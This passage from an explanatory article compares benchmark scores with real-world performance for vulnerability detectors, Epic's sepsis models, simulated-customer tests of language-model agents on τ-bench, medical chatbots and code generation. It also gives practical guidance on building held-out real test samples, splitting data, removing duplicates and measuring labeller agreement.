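The standard benchmarks and the later tests follow different protocols, so the drop from 96% to 88.4% may partly reflect different pictures or settings. The drop from 88.4% to 58.6% is more reliable because both figures come from the same protocol. None of these figures measures performance in actual use, but evidence from circulating material also suggests that detectors do worse there. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test set of online images that had fooled people, on which leading detectors performed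 close to chance. It also describes a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

### Vulnerability detectors on better-labelled code

A vulnerability detector checks source code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Researchers trained early detectors on Juliet and SARD, two collections of synthetic code, but later moved to real code because the synthetic examples lacked the complexity of real flaws. One of the largest recorded drops in a detector's score came after that move.

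*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined BigVul, a popular collection of functions from open-source projects. BigVul's makers looked up code changes that had fixed a known vulnerability and labelled every function altered in them as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues then built a stricter collection, PrimeVul, which counts a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function changed by a security fix, or if the entry in the US national vulnerability database points to it. They also removed duplicates, and they trained models on older code and tested them on the newest.

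They trained StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters, in two ways:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 | Vulnerable functions caught at 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.20% | 68.26% | 30.9% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.09% | 3.09% | 3.2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.02% | 18.05% | 10.4% |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly even as it became useless as a detector. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so a program that labeled every function safe would reach 97.3% accuracy, higher than either version of StarCoder2.

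F1 is also lower on PrimeVul because vulnerable functions are rarer there, which reduces precision. This rarity doesn't affect the last column, which fixes the share of safe functions that set off a false alarm. That column still shows a tenfold drop, so rarity can't explain the whole failure. Even after retraining, the detector would find about 72 of the 695 flaws in the test set and raise about 126 false alarms.

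Poor labels explain much of the original score. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that only 25% of the functions BigVul labels vulnerable actually are. The rest include functions that a programmer tidied up in the same change as a security fix. To reach an F1 of 68.26%, the detector must have flagged at least 52% of the functions labelled vulnerable, even if it raised no false alarms. If the estimate holds for the test set, more than half of the functions it was credited with catching were not vulnerable. The detector had learned to predict which functions a security fix would change. Under PrimeVul's stricter rule, many of these functions had a different correct label, which is a labelling shift.

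Leakage also raised the BigVul score. Of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set, 12.7% were exact copies of functions in the training set. Because the data were split at random, a model could also train on later code and be tested on earlier code, sometimes from the same fix. The retrained model had neither advantage, so its F1 of 18.05% is a fairer estimate of how well StarCoder2 can do this task.

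PrimeVul may in turn be too hard in one respect, because it asks whether a single function is vulnerable, although some flaws arise only from how several functions work together. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) suggests that a yes-or-no question may oversimplify the problem. A security engineer would normally look at the surrounding program. *SecCodePRM* (2026) found that general-purpose models still had difficulty with incomplete code, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained for security did better than a 120-billion-parameter general model.

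Ding and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4. Those models' scores don't show what current systems can find, particularly systems that can search a whole project and run its code. But the faults in BigVul would inflate a newer model's score just as easily.

### Epic's sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic Systems is a large American supplier of electronic health records. In 2018 it released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model was based on more than 400,000 real patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

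*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

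Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies at 11 sites and got 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

A difference in how common sepsis is can't lower AUROC by itself, so if the patients explain the fall, they must have differed in other ways. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the nine-hospital study found that the model performed worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients often show signs that resemble sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it. This would be an input shift between the hospitals where Epic tested the model and those that bought it.

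Different definitions of sepsis are a plausible alternative explanation for the gap. Sepsis has no single test, so researchers infer it from records. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors accepts that Epic's analysis isn't wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team also required clinical signs and dated the onset differently. Another hospital's study that also used diagnostic codes got 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic and the Michigan team may therefore have tested the same model against different correct answers. The hospitals also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the definition.

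Leakage may also have inflated the model's score. Epic's model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began. The model was no better than guessing in that period, when a warning would be most useful.

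Epic defended the model partly on the choice of threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as recommending a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses, to reduce false alarms. That would work, but the model would also miss more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC would still be 0.63.

### A successor that held up

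Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each health system can train this version on its own records before using it. It also uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The model's AUROC was 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at the four systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 on 198,494 encounters in a fifth system, after training the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters.

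Training on local records is the most obvious reason for the improvement, because the model learns from the same sort of patients it will be used on. But Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and neither team tested the second version without local training. At the four systems, the researchers also ran the old model on the same patients with the same definition. It scored between 0.65 and 0.84, lower than the new model at every site, so a more convenient definition can't fully explain the better results.

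The definition of sepsis still makes a large difference to the score. For the same patients and predictions, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, and 0.85 with the one used for public-health surveillance. The score also depends on what is counted. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems, the model scored 0.90 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.76 when every prediction during the stay counted separately. A developer who compared scores calculated in different ways could make a model appear to fail or succeed.

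The model's alerts might have inflated the results at the four systems where staff saw them. An alert can lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the prediction count as correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which is evidence against this. Stronger evidence comes from the fifth system, where the AUROC was just as good even though no clinician saw the model's scores.

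However, the four-system study left out some of the hardest patients, those who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's predictions for them. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. At a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases, the model would catch only 42% of all cases.

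Epic had reported that, at 60% sensitivity, between 14% and 20% of alerts would be correct. Dutta and colleagues observed 20%, and the four systems between 13% and 26%. These results roughly matched Epic's forecast, but at most sites at least three of every four alerts were false alarms.

### Epic's other models

Researchers have more reason to publish a study showing that a famous product fails than one showing that it works as advertised, so a list of well-known cases probably overstates how often test scores mislead. The review by Patel and colleagues partly avoids this bias because it covers every Epic prediction model for which they could find an outside validation, regardless of the results.

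| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside studies | Range across outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |

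Two of the six kept almost exactly the same score, and the readmission model's score fell by only 0.03. The deterioration model has the strongest evidence, with seven studies and 542,983 encounters. It predicts an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward. Hospitals record both as dated events, so they are less open to dispute than a diagnosis of sepsis. That may be one reason the model's score did not drop much.

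The AUROC of the model that predicts death within about a year fell from the 0.89 Epic reported to 0.76 in outside studies, even though death is a clear outcome. Two of the three outside studies included only cancer patients, and it is harder to rank seriously ill people by risk than to separate the ill from the healthy. In the third study, which followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the AUROC was 0.82. The choice of patients therefore probably explains part of the fall, though 0.82 is still well below 0.89.

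Even the deterioration model's results varied widely, from 0.63 in a study of 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 in surgical patients at one hospital. For every model with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between sites and studies rather than chance. A hospital that bought the deterioration model because its average matched the advertised score could still have found that it worked poorly on its own patients.

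## Language-model assistants and agents tested with simulated or tidy inputs

Unlike a deepfake detector, which developers can test on a fixed set of recordings, an assistant affects its next input by what it writes. A customer will reply differently to a confusing question than to a clear one, and a file of old messages can't capture that difference. Many developers therefore test an assistant or agent by having it talk to a user simulator. The score then depends partly on how closely the simulated customer resembles a real one.

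### Replacing simulated customers with people

τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task the simulated customer gets a written goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent gets the company's policies, a customer database, and tools for searching and changing it. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected result and awards a pass or a fail.

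Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, kept the tasks, the agent and the scoring program the same but hired 451 people to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. The agent in the main experiment was always GPT-5.2, so apart from chance, any difference in its success came from the customer's side of the conversation.

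In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only a name and a ZIP code, later couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues measured such differences in four areas:

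- *communication style*, such as the length and politeness of messages
- *information pattern*, or how much customers reveal per message and how early
- *clarification*, which includes questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- *error reaction*, which includes frustration, accusations and changes of approach

The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Area | Feature | People | Simulator |
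|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
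| Error reaction | Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

To turn each feature into a score, the researchers used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's value and H the human value, then

Dice = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

Equal values give 100. GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6 for politeness and 6.7 for very short messages. The score for an area is the average of its feature scores. This method compares averages, so a simulator that was mildly polite in every conversation could score 100 even if real customers were either very polite or not polite at all.

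The error-reaction score is the least certain of the four because the software searched all of a customer's messages for particular words and phrases, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. For example, a customer who writes "instead" may have changed their mind.

### Calibration error and the User-Sim Index

A simulator could talk unlike a customer and still produce the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured success separately, with an *expected calibration error* that they adapted from earlier work on τ-bench. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to the agent's average success with all the simulators, and calculated

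ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p's are the agent's success rates at that level with the simulator and with people.

Measuring the error separately at each difficulty level keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose the success rate on 60 easy tasks is 90% with the simulator and 80% with people, while the rate on 40 hard tasks is 40% with the simulator and 50% with people. The overall rates are close, at 70% and 68%, but the calibration error is 0.10 because the rates differ by 10 percentage points at each level.

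People and simulators also filled in a survey about the agent after each conversation. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the simulator's rating and the person's. The *User-Sim Index* averages all six results, with D1 to D4 standing for the four behavioural scores:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + 100·(1 − MAE)] / 6

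The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the human groups with one another.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
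| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 74.6 | 0.117 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but its calibration error was less than half as large and equal to the error between groups of people. A high index therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. A developer who wants to predict the success rate should look at the calibration error, and one who wants to study how conversations go wrong should look at the behavioural scores. Groups of people this small also differ from one another, with an error of 0.081, so part of DeepSeek's error of 0.119 is probably due to chance.

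GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues think simulators make the job easier by volunteering information, cooperating when the agent makes mistakes, and never showing real frustration. That is plausible, but the study didn't vary these behaviours one at a time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results suggest that behaviour and success are only loosely related.

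A poor simulator can also lower the score, for example by forgetting what the customer is supposed to ask for. Four of the simulators were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with each of them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated role-play instructions.

Because people talked to only one agent, the study can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. The researchers repeated part of the simulated test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but without human customers, and the five simulators they tried kept roughly the same order of realism.

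### Pass marks and people's ratings

A program's pass-or-fail grades also poorly matched what people thought of the agent. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as fails, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as passes. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were nearly the same for passes and fails.

Refusals explain some of the disagreement. If company policy forbids a refund, an agent that refuses one has done its job, but the customer doesn't get the money. The program passed the agent in 81% of the conversations that participants described as unsuccessful for a policy reason the agent had clearly explained. The program can also fail an agent that solved the problem in an acceptable way the program's makers didn't expect. Other researchers have found faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

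People's judgements aren't a perfect standard either. A customer may believe a refund went through when the agent has entered the wrong amount. A shop needs to know whether its records are right and whether its customers are satisfied, and these results suggest it has to measure the two separately.

Using a language model to fill in the survey didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale that spans two points. It also gave much higher ratings than people for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion.

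### Paid participants are not customers

The tests with human participants still differ from real use. Participants were paid to play a role and had no money or travel plans of their own at stake. They read their goal and details from a card, while a real customer might have to search old emails for an order number or might not know exactly what to ask for. All lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language.

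The researchers also had GPT-5 judge whether each participant had played the role and answered the survey properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. One researcher had judged 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that the researcher had found acceptable. If the filter removed people who misread the card or gave up early, the remaining conversations were tidier than the full set.

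Real customers may be vaguer and less patient than participants, which would make 63.6% too high. But they may also try harder because they actually want the refund, which would make it too low.

### Error by dialect, age and country

A simulator may also represent some customers better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and GPT-4o as the agent throughout. To choose the tasks, the researchers had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task. They then picked three tasks at each success level, from zero to five successes, so the simulated average was 50% by design.

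The researchers recruited about 40 people per group, but found only 22 of the oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the agent's success with each group and the calibration error, in percentage points, between that group and the simulated customer.

| Group | Age | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
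| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English as a whole, almost exactly the simulated 50%, but 39.4% of the time with AAVE speakers. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulated rate was therefore about right for Standard American English speakers but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers.

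The study can't show that dialect itself caused the difference, because all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black. The figure for the oldest AAVE group comes from at most 88 conversations, so its 95% margin of error is at least ten points either way. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Even where the averages matched, the simulator gave inaccurate success rates at individual levels of difficulty. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%.

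The way the researchers chose the hardest tasks could have caused part of the error on them. An agent with a true success rate of 30.8% on a task would still fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, so tasks picked because the agent failed them five times will tend to look easier on the next attempt, whoever plays the customer. This selection effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. It is also less of a problem in Zhou and colleagues' study, where each difficulty level depends on results from all the simulators.

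The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Developers who studied only simulated failures would probably concentrate on the agent's mistakes and pay too little attention to helping customers who misunderstand or omit something.

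### Medical advice

In medicine, performance fell even further when models got their information from people instead of complete written descriptions. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the language models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, but those conversations did not predict the results with people.

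A model working alone gets the whole scenario at once, but a person using it may leave out an important symptom or choose something other than the model's correct suggestion. Either would lower the joint score even if the model's medical knowledge were sound. As in the τ-bench studies, the participants were acting, so people who are really ill could do better or worse.

Reviews of medical benchmarks also find lower scores on tests that resemble practice, but it is harder to tell why. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of medical knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice, but the two ranges come from different tests, models and scoring methods. One of the practice tests took its cases from ten leading medical journals, which probably favour unusual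 cases, so its low scores may reflect difficulty more than realism.

Gong and colleagues cite a more informative comparison from another study, in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% on *case vignettes* (written summaries of a patient's symptoms and history) and 62.7% when the model had to draw the information out in a dialogue. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* also reports a drop on neurosurgical board questions. Dialogue tests therefore show a weakness that vignettes miss. But the Oxford trial suggests that these tests can still miss much of what goes wrong with real people, at least when a language model plays the patient.

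In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested newer models: OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and become more serious. In one, a patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages mention diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and odd breathing, which together suggest a dangerous complication.

In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, although several of those replies also included questions. No first reply to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or medication. All three models did better when the first message was "chest hurt", which sounds alarming.

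A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the 9 cases to none, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. The main experiment used fixed scripts and ran each combination once, so it shows that newer models can still start badly, but not how often patients would come to harm. A vignette would have mentioned the diabetes at the outset, so a test with vignettes wouldn't reveal this problem.

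### Programming tasks from real projects

A similar contrast appears in code generation, even without conversation. In object-oriented programming, a *class* bundles data with the functions that work on it. ClassEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests models on writing 100 Python classes that its makers invented. Researchers often call these tasks synthetic, although people wrote them by hand. Like generated tests, they don't come from real use.

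Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, tested seven models on the synthetic benchmark ClassEval and on 400 classes from open-source projects. They gave each model a skeleton of the class, with the names of its functions and any descriptions the programmers had written, and asked it to fill in the code. The models were Qwen 2.5 Coder, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS, Codestral, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their code passed 84% to 89% of the automatic tests on ClassEval and 25% to 34% on the real classes.

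Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results. Half of the real classes came from projects that appeared after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data, and the models did about equally well on those and on older classes.

The quality of the automatic tests is a more serious concern, because they exercised 93.2% of the branches in ClassEval's code but only 58.7% in the real code. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the gap between the two benchmarks shrank only slightly. The gap also remained when they looked separately at classes that depend little on other code and those that depend on it heavily.

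They couldn't rule out the effect of missing context, because every real class came without the rest of its project. In one of their examples, the original function returns a web domain by calling `get_domain`, which is defined elsewhere in the project. A programmer would look up `get_domain`, but a model given only the skeleton has nothing to show that it exists.

The classes are real, but the task isn't quite one that developers set in practice. Developers usually work inside a project, and their requests are often less orderly than a skeleton, which is why some researchers rewrite coding tasks in the style of real requests. The 25% to 34% range is good evidence that high scores on invented classes don't carry over to real ones under these conditions, but weaker evidence about a coding agent that can search the whole project.

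Later papers cite this finding more often than they test it. *OpenClassGen* (2025) cites the same percentages, and *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) cites earlier studies to support the claim that real classes cause more problems with dependencies and context. The newest model in Rahman and colleagues' comparison is GPT-5, released in August 2025.

### Whether stronger models will close the gap

Many of these models are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones will probably do better. The evidence for this depends on whether the newer model plays the customer or the agent.

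Newer OpenAI models scored higher at simulating customers. Their User-Sim Index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Other companies' models did not improve in the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. One likely reason is that companies train assistants to be clear, polite and helpful, which prepares them poorly to play customers who are curt or missing information.

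Calibration error similarly fell from 0.339 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.096 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.172 for GPT-5.1. Seshadri and colleagues found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the newer Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They had no human results for the full set, but on the 18 tasks that people did try, the agent had less success on average with people than with the simulated customer. The newer simulator may well have moved the score further from the human one.

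Better instructions don't reliably make simulated users more realistic either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, acting as the user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

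Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results. When they told the simulator to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers re-sorted the 18 tasks by difficulty after each change, using only five new runs per task.

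Training a simulator on real conversations might work better. The four specially trained models in Zhou and colleagues' study scored only 46.9 to 67.2, but at least three had only seven or eight billion parameters, and none was trained on the human τ-bench conversations. A larger model trained on a company's own service records could do better, though it would need to be tested against customers whose conversations it hadn't seen.

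A stronger agent may well help real users more, but it won't necessarily close the gap. In the Oxford trial, the models working alone already identified 94.9% of conditions, so better diagnosis from a complete description could add at most 5.1 points. Closing the remaining gap of about 60 points would require better communication with the person. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, one instruction changed the order in which all three models asked questions and gave advice, which gives some reason for optimism that communication can improve.

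In the programming study, every model scored at least 40 points lower on real classes than on invented ones, a much larger difference than the nine points between the best and worst of the seven models on real classes. An agent that can open the project, find `get_domain` and run the code might close much of the gap between real and invented classes, but testing this would require real classes and the projects they came from.

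## Drawing a held-out sample of real cases

Developers who suspect that a synthetic test is too easy can generate harder cases, add spelling mistakes or tell the simulated customers to be vaguer. Any of these changes might bring the score closer to performance in real use or move it further away, as re-instructing some of the simulators did. Developers need real cases to find out which.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out this problem for training data. Suppose a hospital has few patient records, adds synthetic ones to its training set, and wants to know whether the resulting model is better. What matters is the model's average error on the patients it will serve. If Q is the distribution of those patients and ℓ(θ; z) is the error of model θ on case z, the developers can estimate that average from m cases drawn from Q:

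L_Q(θ) ≈ (1/m) · Σ ℓ(θ; z)

If the hospital can test the model only on its own past patients, and the model is then used at a clinic with different patients, the improvement might vanish or turn into a loss. The hospital couldn't detect this from its own data. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency. Developers often turn to synthetic data because they lack data from the target population, but without that data they can't tell whether the synthetic data helped.

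Their paper doesn't cover tests on simulated data, but its argument applies to them too. A shop can't tell whether its synthetic test gives the right score without a rough idea of what that score is, and generating more synthetic messages won't provide one.

Checking a model takes far fewer cases than training one. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of hundreds of cases for checking and thousands for training. The shop needs a *held-out real sample*, a set of real cases that developers use only to measure the model and keep out of training, prompt design and model selection.

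### Choosing the population and drawing at random

The shop should first write down which cases the score is meant to describe. It might choose every refund conversation in the website's chat between January and June, including those that customers abandoned. The period matters because many refund requests in January are for unwanted Christmas presents, which are rare by June.

The list of conversations can be incomplete without anyone noticing. For example, an old contact form may have rejected messages without an order number, so the archive has no such messages. Comparing the list with an independent record can reveal these gaps. If the payment system shows 5,000 refunds and only 3,800 match a conversation on the list, the shop should find out how the other 1,200 were requested.

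Each case should include the order record and earlier messages as they stood when the customer wrote. Today's order record may already show the refund the customer asked for, which would give the assistant the answer. An implausibly high score on cases whose records were later updated is a sign of this mistake.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its draft guidance for medical device manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts that developers may need to remove incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records from training data, but says they should process test data only in ways that match what the model will meet in use. If customers will send the assistant blurred photographs, those photographs have to stay in the sample.

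The shop should then draw cases at random from the whole list, before anyone picks out interesting ones. Staff asked to choose "typical" conversations will tend to remember the strange or annoying ones. Hard cases are still worth collecting, but they should go in a separate set with its own score. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 72% of 200 random cases and 40% of 100 hard ones. Pooling them gives 61%, which isn't the success rate for customers in general or for the hard cases.

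To get more cases of a rare kind, the shop can draw a fixed number from each kind and weight each kind's results by its share of the full list. This works only if the shop records how many cases of each kind were on that list. If a sample's mix differs from the list's by more than chance would explain, and nobody recorded a reason, the sample probably wasn't random.

### Splitting the data and finding duplicates

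Developers usually set test cases aside by assigning each row of a table at random to development or testing. This can put one of a customer's messages about a kettle in development and another about the same kettle in testing. The random split in BigVul sometimes separated code from the same security fix in this way. A shop that buys a finished model has the same problem if its developers, while writing the prompt, read messages from customers who also appear in the test.

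Splitting by time, site or user keeps related cases together, and the right choice depends on what the shop wants to claim. To predict next quarter's performance, it should develop on older conversations and test on newer ones. To sell the assistant to other shops, it should test on shops that contributed nothing to development. Splitting by user suits a product that will mostly serve new people, but it would understate performance if most customers return and the assistant can legitimately use their history.

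The FDA generally expects test data to come from different clinical sites than the development data, partly because models can rely on shortcuts, as the image detectors did. Its guidance gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, which a model could learn to associate with cancer.

To check for such problems, developers can score the system on both a random split and a grouped one. A much higher score on the random split suggests that the system benefits from having seen the same customers or sites. Part of the difference may also come from later cases being harder, and the test should measure that difficulty.

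Near-duplicates can survive even a careful split, because different customers paste the same template or forward the same email. Developers can find many of them by ignoring capitals and numbers, comparing short runs of words, and reading the closest pairs. When a development case matches a test case, it is better to delete the development copy, because deleting test copies would leave the test set with too many unusual messages.

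Duplicates within the test sample need different treatment. If one customer sends the same message three times because the page froze, the shop can count it once. But if 5% of customers independently write "where is my refund", removing all but one of those messages would change the frequencies the sample is meant to preserve. The shop can instead keep one copy and weight it by the number of messages it represents.

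### Labelling with two people

Two people should separately decide the correct outcome of each case without seeing the assistant's answer, because they may accept a plausible mistake if they see it first. The FDA recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions, and asks manufacturers to describe how they resolve disagreements.

The simple rate of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two employees each approve 80% of requests. If they decided at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e,

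κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low value often means the written policy is unclear, so the shop should settle the policy before blaming the labellers or the assistant.

A third person can decide the disputed cases, but the shop should keep the original labels too. Suppose the labellers agree on 180 of 200 cases and the assistant handles 135 of those correctly. The score is 67.5% if all 20 disputed cases count as failures and 77.5% if they all count as successes. Dropping them would give 75% and hide this uncertainty.

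### Sealing and replacing the sample

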